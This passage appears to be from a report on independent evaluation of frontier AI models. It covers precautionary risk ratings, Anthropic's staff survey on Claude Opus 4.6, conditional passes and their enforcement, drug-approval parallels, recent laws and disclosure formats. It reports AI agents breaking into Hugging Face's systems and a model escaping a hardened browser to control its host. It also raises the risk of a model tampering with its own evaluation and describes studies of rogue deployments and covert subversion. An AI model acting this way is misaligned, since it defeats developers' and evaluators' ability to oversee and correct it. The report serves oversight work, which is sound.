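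In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but OpenAI suspected contamination. It built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra does meet the Critical threshold.

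The precaution was therefore correct in hindsight, though it caused OpenAI some delay. OpenAI also slowed other work in those weeks, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency partly to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't clear how much the doubt about Astra alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

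A default is useful only if everyone agrees on what it triggers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI rejected this reading of its framework but admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). In July, after the Hugging Face incident, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* similarly complains that OpenAI's security standard for High models is too vague for outsiders to check whether the company meets it.

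Precautionary ratings are also easy to misread. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, but Sam Altman posted that it was the company's first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). Someone who saw only the post would think OpenAI had established the capability. Researchers who later use the rating to study how fast models are improving could make the same mistake.

A default also doesn't remove the need for a verdict, because the developer still has to show that the model is below the next threshold. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it also had to rule out the need for anything stronger, which had become much harder to do less than a year later.

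### The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next threshold for autonomous research, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the limits that Anthropic had set for ruling this out. In a task to speed up low-level code, it made the code 427 times faster with experimental supporting software and 190 times faster with the standard set-up. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold gain would take an expert about 40 hours. On a set of research tasks it scored 0.612, just above 0.6, the score at which Anthropic could no longer be confident that a model was below the threshold. It missed some other targets. For example, it passed 66% of the harder tests for a compiler it had to write, and the target was 90%.

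Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold. It relied primarily on the survey of 16 technical staff that METR had doubted in its review of the Sabotage Risk Report. Eleven thought it unlikely that better tools could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do so. Anthropic contacted the last five because several had given other answers that conflicted with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, which left none of the 16 expecting the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

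METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this survey. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result. If the acceptable risk is anywhere near the 2% in the worked example, the survey couldn't show that the model's risk was low enough. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

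The wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that the survey was a main input on whether the model had reached the threshold, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so anyone who had misread the question in the other direction had no chance to change their answer. METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on staff, but it saw only summaries of them. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

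Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that a 10% chance of having reached the threshold should be enough to treat the model as if it had, because the task is to rule the capability out, not to call it unlikely. He also asks how many people would have had to answer yes to change the decision. Anthropic hadn't set a number beforehand, though it expected a model at the threshold to receive many such answers. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to pause development. Mowshowitz himself thinks releasing the model under ASL-3 was correct, but he doesn't trust the process to give the right answer for a stronger model.

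In its defence, Anthropic says its tests cover short, well-defined tasks, while a researcher has to manage ambiguous work over weeks. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 lost track of context in large codebases, struggled to revise plans and misjudged which solutions were simple. Anthropic also found real research tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. It surveyed people in a range of roles because heavy users' work tends to be unusually easy to automate.

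Anthropic acknowledged that it was in a "gray zone" and took most of the precautions that crossing the threshold would have required. It already had ASL-3 security, and five days after the launch it published its Sabotage Risk Report as the required written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with dangerous goals to an acceptable level. Declaring the threshold crossed would therefore have changed less than the critics suggest.

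The best argument against Anthropic's verdict is that it went further than the evidence. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.6 does not cross the threshold, but its evidence supported only "we can't rule it out, so we are applying the safeguards". Saying that instead would have had little downside. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It based its own view on its tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also pointed out that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, so ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic reported that the staff it surveyed estimated their productivity gains from Opus 4.6 at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

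### Commercial pressure and the search for a lenient evaluator

Developers and the public can disagree about a verdict even when they agree on the evidence. A developer loses all the revenue from a product it wrongly holds back, but other people suffer much of the damage if it releases an unsafe one. If the developer in the worked example bears only a tenth of that damage, its *R* is 5 instead of 50 and its limit rises from 2% to about 17%. It would then give a plain pass after the flawed test without being dishonest. Developers who judge their own models should therefore not be the only ones to set the cost ratio.

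Pressure to release also makes the tests worse. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it. A model with dangerous goals could have tampered with its own results. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant in this case because it had found no sign of such goals, but warned that staff on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calls the reliance on a survey "objectively nuts" but adds that neither Anthropic nor its competitors face any meaningful pressure to do better. The delays to Astra show that a developer will sometimes accept a commercial cost, though OpenAI accepted those delays just after a public incident.

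A developer that hires outside evaluators can look for a lenient one. Even if all evaluators are equally careful, it can keep trying them until one passes its system. Suppose it tries up to five, each using the sound test from the worked example, and publishes the first pass. If the evaluators' errors are independent, almost every safe system will pass at least once, but so will 23% of unsafe ones. The chance that a system with a published pass is unsafe is then about 2.5%, while a reader who knows of only one evaluation will think it is 0.6%. If one of the five evaluators uses the flawed test, the chance rises to about 5.4%.

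Readers could correct for this if they knew how many evaluations had started. Anthropic could veto METR's review of its claims about automated research, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If Anthropic had blocked the review, people would have noticed that it never appeared. Announcing each evaluation at the start would make it harder to hide an unfavourable verdict, although a developer could still ask evaluators about their methods beforehand and hire only the least demanding.

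## Setting conditions and enforcing them

After the flawed test in the worked example, a conditional pass had an expected loss of 0.76, compared with 0.95 for withholding the verdict and keeping the system off the market. If the developer ignores the condition, the expected loss rises to 2.35, the same as for a plain pass. A conditional pass is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the developer ignores the condition is below about 12%. That chance depends largely on how the evaluator writes the condition and who enforces it.

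### What makes a condition worth attaching

A condition should meet five criteria:

- It answers a named flaw. If the grader missed working exploits, a promise to train more security staff leaves the doubt where it was.
- Someone other than the developer can check it, using evidence that the developer can't quietly edit.
- It has an owner and a date, so that one person has to explain a delay.
- It limits harm in the meantime, because the system may turn out to be unsafe.
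- The pass ends automatically if the developer misses the condition.

The last criterion requires the developer to produce evidence to keep the pass. Without it, the evaluator would have to reopen the case and argue for withdrawal, perhaps against a client who is paying for the next evaluation.

Ending a pass automatically when the developer misses a deadline can be hard on customers who depend on the system and didn't cause the delay. The evaluator can soften this by ending the pass for new customers first, or by allowing one short extension that only someone outside the developer can grant, since a deadline wouldn't bind a developer that could extend it itself.

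The evaluator must also be free to announce that the pass has ended. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause, which lets a developer leave an arrangement before publication, may make companies more willing to take part but also lets them block adverse findings. A developer with such a clause could fail to meet a condition and keep advertising the pass.

### Limits on use, safeguards, repeat tests and monitoring

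| Kind of condition | Example | Flaw it suits | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Only vetted security firms get access | The evaluator couldn't test some uses | Try to get access from an ordinary account |
| Added safeguard | A classifier blocks requests for exploits | The test couldn't rule out a dangerous ability | Attack the safeguard |
| Repeat test | The evaluator fixes the grader and marks the attempts again | A broken task or a faulty grader | Run the test, or read the logs |
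| Monitoring | Staff review flagged conversations every day | The model recognised the test | Plant known cases and count how many the monitor catches |

Of the four, the repeat test is the most direct way to check whether the original verdict was right. Limits and safeguards only reduce the damage while the doubt remains, so an evaluator who attaches only those will probably still have the same doubt a year later.

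*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how a repeat test could work after a company has corrected a fault. The company documents what it did and why, and sends this to the outside verifier and the body that oversees the verifier. The verifier then retests in proportion to the problem and checks whether the correction broke anything related that worked before. For example, a model trained to refuse exploit requests may also start refusing to fix security bugs.

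If the model detected that it was being tested the first time, monitoring real use is more informative than repeating the test, but monitoring finds harm only after the harm has begun. It limits that harm only if someone reads the alarms promptly and someone has the authority to restrict the model and a deadline for doing so.

The evaluator has to test an added safeguard before relying on it. Otherwise the conditional pass depends on an untested safeguard to make up for a flawed test of the model.

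No one can reliably withdraw or tighten these conditions once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People can run their own copies, remove the safeguards and ignore the limits. The evaluator should therefore insist on the repeat test before an open-weight release, or withhold the verdict.

### Rewriting a vague condition

Suppose the grader in the 200-attempt exploit test rejected some working exploits, and the evaluator drafts this condition: "The developer will strengthen its cyber testing, monitor the model for misuse and take appropriate action." Nobody could show that the developer had broken it. It also doesn't mention the grader, so the developer could comply in good faith without fixing it.

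A checkable version needs more words:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The grader rejected working exploits (deviation log, entry 7) |
| Limit until the repair | Only the 40 security firms on the attached list may use the model for exploit work |
| Check on the limit | Each week the evaluator sends 300 varied exploit requests from ordinary accounts; if the model helps with any of them, the pass is suspended until the developer closes the gap and the evaluator repeats the check |
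| Repair | Two reviewers regrade all 200 attempts from the stored transcripts |
| Criterion | The 95% upper limit on the success rate is below 20% |
| Owners and dates | The developer's head of security supplies the transcripts by 15 January 2027; the lead evaluator reports the result by 12 February |
| If anyone misses a date | The pass ends that day without a further decision, and the developer closes access until there is a new verdict |

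If the block fails for 1% of requests, 300 independent requests have a 95% chance of revealing a failure, while 50 have only a 40% chance. A failure rate of 0.1% might be acceptable, but an evaluator who sends 300 requests each week and suspends the pass after any failure would still suspend it in about one week out of four. The evaluator should decide which failure rate is tolerable before choosing the number of requests and the response to a failure.

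Under the last row, the pass ends even if the evaluator causes the delay, because the doubt about the model remains. The contract can name a second evaluator to take over if the first can't finish.

### What happened to conditionally approved medicines

Medicines regulators have used conditional verdicts for decades, so there is a record of how often companies meet the conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs against serious diseases. A company can get it by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Tumour shrinkage, for example, may predict longer life. The company then generally has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

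The European Commission can grant a drug a conditional marketing authorisation while some data are still missing, after the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has assessed it. The drug has to address an unmet medical need, its benefits have to outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, and the company has to be likely to supply the missing data. The benefit of having the drug immediately also has to outweigh the risk from the missing data. The authorisation lasts one year, and to renew it the company reports on its "specific obligations", such as completing a particular trial by a particular date.

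The European authorisation therefore has an expiry date, while the American approval normally continues until the FDA acts to remove it.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) tracked the outcomes of the FDA's accelerated approvals for cancer drugs. The study counted each use of a drug separately and had more than five years of follow-up for 46 uses approved from 2013 to 2017.

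| Outcome | Number of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still unresolved, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 | 15% |

A confirmatory trial had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life in only 20 of the 46 cases (43%), so at least 9 of the 29 conversions must have happened without such evidence. Of the 48 conversions in the wider sample, which covered approvals up to 2023, the FDA based 19 on longer survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time before the disease gets worse. Progression-free survival is often a surrogate itself, so in many cases the FDA accepted one substitute measurement as confirmation of another.

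The study shows that a drug can move from conditional to full approval while the question that made its approval conditional remains unanswered. It doesn't show that the FDA was wrong to approve these drugs early, because a drug without a proven survival benefit may still help. Patients may value a longer period before their disease worsens, and a trial can miss a real effect. The study also covers only cancer drugs.

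Withdrawal can also take years after evidence against a drug emerges. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth. A large confirmatory trial reported in 2019 found that the drug didn't work, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA a faster withdrawal procedure and let it require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

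Ending an authorisation can also be slow in Europe, despite annual expiry. The EMA's experts recommended in September 2023 that the Commission stop renewing the authorisation for Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The authorisation ended in March 2025, after re-examinations and appeals from patients and the company.

AI evaluators can avoid some of these problems more easily than drug regulators can. A confirmatory trial may take years because researchers have to wait for patients' outcomes, but an evaluator can often repeat a model test in weeks. Evaluators therefore have little excuse for letting a conditional pass outlast the model's commercial life. They can follow Congress's example by arranging the repeat test, including its staff, access and budget, before giving the pass.

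The condition should also state the claim the repeat test must support. If the doubt is whether a model can break into real networks, another quiz about hacking would only confirm one surrogate measure with another.

### How AI companies respond to adverse findings

Conditional passes for AI systems are too rare for anyone to have done a comparable study. The nearest evidence is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the findings.

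The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classified 211 as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

The paper identified no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

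The 86% may include problems that companies fixed. A company that corrected a fault privately, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If companies had dealt with half of the 154 findings in either of these ways, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies may also have had little time to respond to the most recent findings.

Another bias could make companies look better than they are, because the study could include only published reports. It would miss any adverse finding that a developer had kept an evaluator from publishing, and such a developer seems less likely than average to act on the finding. Readers might also discount the conclusions slightly because Casper contributed to the paper in which Brundage and colleagues advocate outside audits, although the study's counts don't depend on that view.

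According to the Belfer Center paper, there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way others can attribute and verify. That evidence doesn't show how often developers would break a condition with an owner and a deadline, since a published finding usually has neither. But an evaluator who needs the chance that a condition is neglected to be below 12% can't get that reassurance from the public record. The paper recommends formal mechanisms for response, correction, verification and follow-up, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

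### When a verdict expires

A verdict can go out of date even if the developer keeps every condition, because the system it sells may no longer be the one the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor fast-changing things such as the model's behaviour and configuration.

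A fixed expiry date is simpler, but some kinds of evidence go out of date faster than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three levels of audit. Evidence about a model's behaviour loses its value fastest, as new jailbreaks, prompting methods and architectures appear. Evidence about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, lasts longer, and evidence about who makes decisions at the company lasts longest. They cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a verdict valid for a year could still be in force after three new releases.

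The evaluator can set a final date for the pass and list the changes that would end it sooner. The changes to list depend on the claim.

| Change after the verdict | Pass on a rule-out claim | Pass on an attainment claim |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under the same model name | Ends | Ends |
| More tokens per task, or new tools | Ends | Usually stands |
| Fewer tokens per task | Usually stands | Ends |
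| A new public jailbreak, with no change to the system | Stands if the evaluator tested the model without safeguards | Ends if the claim is that the safeguards work |

In this table, "ends" means that the pass no longer applies until someone retests the changed system. The developer's promise not to change anything isn't enough because, as the last row shows, attackers can make a verdict on safeguards obsolete even if the system stays the same.

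Developers adjust most AI products constantly, so a rule that any change voids a verdict would leave most products without one. Under EU law, a certified system that keeps learning in use doesn't need a new assessment for a change that the provider described in advance and the original assessment covered. An evaluator could similarly agree with the developer on a list of permitted changes, and run a short test after any other change to see whether the full evaluation needs repeating.

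That short test should compare the system with the version the evaluator originally tested, not with the latest update. Otherwise a developer could hide a large change by splitting it into small ones.

Usually only the developer knows about a change to the system when it happens, so the verdict should list the changes that the developer must report before making them. The evaluator also needs a way to catch unreported changes, such as sending the system the same questions every week and comparing the answers. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that evaluators who work inside companies publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and each report would be a good time to check that earlier verdicts still hold.

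### What the law provided in December 2026

At the end of 2026, few laws gave an outside evaluator power to enforce a condition, and none of the laws discussed below has a full set of rules for flawed evidence.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a condition with a date and a consequence. Under Article 44, notified bodies, which are certifiers authorised by governments, issue certificates that last at most five years for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, and four years for other high-risk systems. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it has to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. A missed deadline doesn't end the certificate automatically, because the body still has to make that decision. It has to give reasons, and the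 provider can appeal.

The Act also covers some flawed evidence. When a notified body assesses a system's technical documentation, it can demand more evidence or further tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself where appropriate. There is a gap after certification, because Article 44 applies when the body finds that the system falls short of the requirements, and a broken test leaves that unknown. A notified body that discovers a faulty grader in its own earlier work would have to retest the system before it could use Article 44.

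Few developers will have to deal with that soon. The EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Providers can assess most systems in the first group themselves. The certificates also don't cover general-purpose models themselves, such as GPT-6 Astra.

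The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) regulates frontier developers directly. Its audit rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, these companies must hire an independent auditor every year. In the version that the state Senate passed, the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report.

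The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explains any material deviations. The law firm Skadden's summary of the final act, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), refers to an explanation of "each deviation". Under either wording, a deviation is a departure from the law's requirements, not a fault in a safety test, so an auditor could find that a developer fully followed its own published framework even if the developer relied on a benchmark with broken tasks.

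SB 315 doesn't specify what the auditor should do if the evidence is too poor to support a conclusion. It requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, so auditors may borrow qualified opinions and disclaimers from financial auditing. The Senate's version sets no deadline for correcting a deviation the auditor reports. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

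California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in its final form in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but doesn't require any developer to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive, so a claimant could still argue that the audit relied on a flawed test.

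SB 813's sanctions apply to the auditor. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation, and these must take into account poor documentation, conflicts of interest, misrepresentations in audit reports and failure to follow appropriate standards. This gives auditors a reason to keep a deviation log. But the law contains no procedure for reopening a disqualified auditor's earlier verdicts, and no rule for how large a flaw must be to change a verdict.

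The second bill became law the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A 2025 draft analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would have required registered auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices". That wording would leave the profession to decide how to treat flawed evidence, and it has not yet agreed on an approach.

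The White House accord of September 2026 has the least force. NPR describes its pledges as voluntary. The companies that signed promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether those systems follow human intentions. A promise to work with an auditor doesn't settle what happens when the auditor's evidence is flawed, or when a company misses a condition.

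| Text | Consequence when something is wrong | Rule for flawed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 44 and related rules | The certifier restricts, suspends or withdraws the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time | More tests before certification; no specific rule in Article 44 for a faulty test found later |
| Illinois SB 315 | The auditor explains deviations; the attorney general can seek penalties | None of its own; refers to auditing standards |
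| California SB 813 | The state can suspend or end the auditor's designation | None |
| California AB 1405 | The state keeps a registry with standards for auditors | Industry best practices, in the 2025 draft |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | None in the pledges NPR describes |

Until the law can enforce a condition, contracts are the most practical way to do so. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system can make payment depend on a current pass and require the developer to notify it within a day if the pass ends. The customer then doesn't have to rely on the evaluator's influence over the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI systems, with stricter ones for uses such as health and defence. A large public buyer could insist that the pass end automatically, a term the developer might refuse to accept from an evaluator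 it pays.

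## Disclosing irregularities to readers of the verdict

A hospital that buys an AI system because it passed an evaluation usually sees only the evaluator's report, not the transcripts or the deviation log, so it depends on the evaluator to describe any flaw that could change its decision to buy.

### What has to accompany the verdict

A report should give six things along with the verdict:

- each material irregularity, in words a buyer would understand;
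- its probable effect on the result, with a direction and a size;
- the result under the other plausible treatments;
- what the evaluator couldn't assess, and why;
- who paid for the evaluation, and on what terms;
- who could edit the report or stop its publication.

Disclosing an irregularity is more useful to readers when the evaluator says how large it was. In the exploit test with 200 attempts and a 20% ceiling, "technical problems affected some runs" could mean 4 invalid runs, which can't change the verdict, or 20, which can. If nobody can estimate the size of an effect, as with evaluation awareness, the evaluator can still give its likely direction and say that the size is unknown.

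ISED's Canadian AI Safety Institute set a shorter minimum for disclosure in a note published on 8 July 2026. Under the note, evaluators should report the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the results' limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The note doesn't mention disclosing who could edit the report, although evaluators should disclose this under AEF-1.

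ISED also wants almost every score reported with a confidence interval. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. An irregularity can widen that range. If 5 of the 17 wrong answers were on questions with a faulty answer key, the score could be as high as 88, and the range would be 74% to about 93%. Reporting only the original interval would overstate how much the test had established.

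### Putting the flaw beside the result

People copy scores into tables, headlines and sales material but rarely include the appendix. The misleading comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 spread this way. Financial auditors reduce this risk by putting the exception in the same sentence as the opinion ("except for the effects of"). An AI evaluator can do the same by writing "about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating", which is harder to misquote than "11.3 hours" with a note forty pages later.

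METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a good example of prominent disclosure, with one important gap. METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them highly robust. Above the summary, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

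METR disclosed the less comfortable facts in a footnote. Any company could have left the project silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR marked a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and the companies removed some supporting details without a note in the text. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and the report did not need the companies' approval.

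A notice that companies could withdraw without readers being told should have appeared next to the redaction statement. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to withdraw, and readers can't tell whether one did. The redacted details probably matter less, since METR saw them and judged that they didn't change its conclusions.

Only material flaws need this prominence. If an evaluator prints all 40 entries of a deviation log above the verdict, most readers will miss the one that matters. The evaluator can give the number of immaterial entries and link to the log. The contract should require the developer to reproduce the whole verdict, including its exceptions, wherever it cites the evaluation. This requirement should cover any list of key findings. Anthropic left Apollo Research's statement on Claude Opus 4.6 out of such a list.

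### Reporting formats

Standard reporting formats make omissions easier to notice. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on 25 earlier papers. It has evaluators justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report six kinds of context. Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to early 2025 to see what evaluators already disclosed. Each item in a report got 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

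| Context | What it includes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | What the evaluator tested, for what use, and when the result becomes obsolete | 1.25 |
| Method | Set-up and interpretation of scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Type of access, time, computing power and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose and paid the auditor | 0.15 |
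| Review and communication | Independent review, contact details and a way to request corrections | 1.10 |

Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information about integrity, including all those from METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Thirteen gave none about access. Most reports discussed limitations, which averaged 1.30, but usually in general terms that readers couldn't connect to a particular choice of method.

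The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. An evaluator who says that nobody reviewed the work and explains why gets full marks for that item. The sample ends in February 2025. METR's later reports on GPT-5.6 Sol and on rogue deployments disclose far more about access and independence, so the averages are a poor guide to METR's current practice.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, cover the test itself in more detail. Their reporting scheme follows an evaluation through design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. They also built a tool that fills in many of the fields automatically from public databases, because evaluators seldom adopt forms they have to complete by hand. Each score is linked to the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule behind it. For instance, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is for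 the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

The tool covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, though some of the missing settings may be in the original reports and never have been entered in the databases. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Readers will rarely notice such disagreements, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

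A more serious drawback for disclosing irregularities is that the tool doesn't cover changes made during a test. It leaves these to other records, such as pre-registrations, on the grounds that evaluators seldom publish such changes. A card could therefore list every setting correctly but omit that the evaluator excluded 20 runs for cheating.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, a framework from Carnegie Mellon, includes a report template to accompany its ratings from 1 to 4. An evaluator who uses the framework should report the rating for each stage as well as the overall rating, because the overall rating can hide a failure at a single stage.

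An evaluator could take the questions about access and payment from Audit Cards and the settings from Evaluation Cards. Whichever format they choose, they should add a separate entry for irregularities and their effect on the verdict. Otherwise both may get only a vague sentence under "limitations".

### What evaluators may keep back

Full openness can do harm, so ISED lets evaluators withhold hazardous data, jailbreaks, and private test questions. It suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer, who may need to know exactly how an attack worked to stop it.

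Hazardous content is seldom a reason to hide an irregularity. A disclosure such as "The grader rejected six working exploits, so the score is too low" would not help an attacker. If even the type of target is sensitive, the evaluator can publish the direction and size of the error and give the details to a government institute.

Publishing a test set's questions lets developers train on them, but keeping them secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Outsiders couldn't inspect most of FrontierMath, for example, before Epoch AI found its many errors. ISED recommends describing how the evaluator wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples. It also proposes keeping part of a benchmark private as a control. If a model scores 80% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones, contamination is a likely explanation.

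Evaluators may also want to hide their questions from the developer, who can often see whatever they send to its servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting evaluators' tests as well as developers' secrets, and considers cryptography and special hardware as ways to do both.

Trade secrets are harder to handle fairly, because the developer usually decides what counts as one and benefits from hiding bad news. An evaluator who has to remove information should mark where it was removed, name the conclusion that depended on it, and say how much less confident readers should be in that conclusion.

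### Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, announced in November 2026, is unusually specific about what Apollo may publish, and Mowshowitz quotes the relevant terms. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims about "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess.

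| Situation | What OpenAI may do | What Apollo may publish |
|---|---|---|
| A report contains confidential information | Request redactions, even of the evidence for a conclusion | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| A finding is unfavourable | Nothing on that ground alone | The finding |
| Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently | Give or refuse a formal attestation | The information if OpenAI attests to it; otherwise, that OpenAI refused and how this limits the conclusions |

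Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor for misbehaving models was switched off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If the logs are missing, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain that it weakens the claim about internal use. Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, so readers may learn that something is missing but not what it is.

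A redaction and a refused attestation should affect the verdict differently. Apollo has seen the redacted evidence and can still rely on it, although readers can't check Apollo's reasoning. After a refused attestation, Apollo may not know whether the engineer was right, so it should qualify or withhold its verdict on that claim. As under ISA 705, the refusal alone doesn't show that the claim is false.

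The ban on redacting a finding for being unfavourable is weaker than it looks. A finding that a monitor was off for two weeks is embarrassing, but it also reveals something about OpenAI's security, so OpenAI could ask to redact it for that reason. Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction protects readers better because Apollo can use it without proving why OpenAI asked for the redaction.

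Even so, these terms improve on the partial veto that OpenAI held over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, though their value will depend on how both sides use them. Apollo did not say when the pilot would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

### Objections to the access terms

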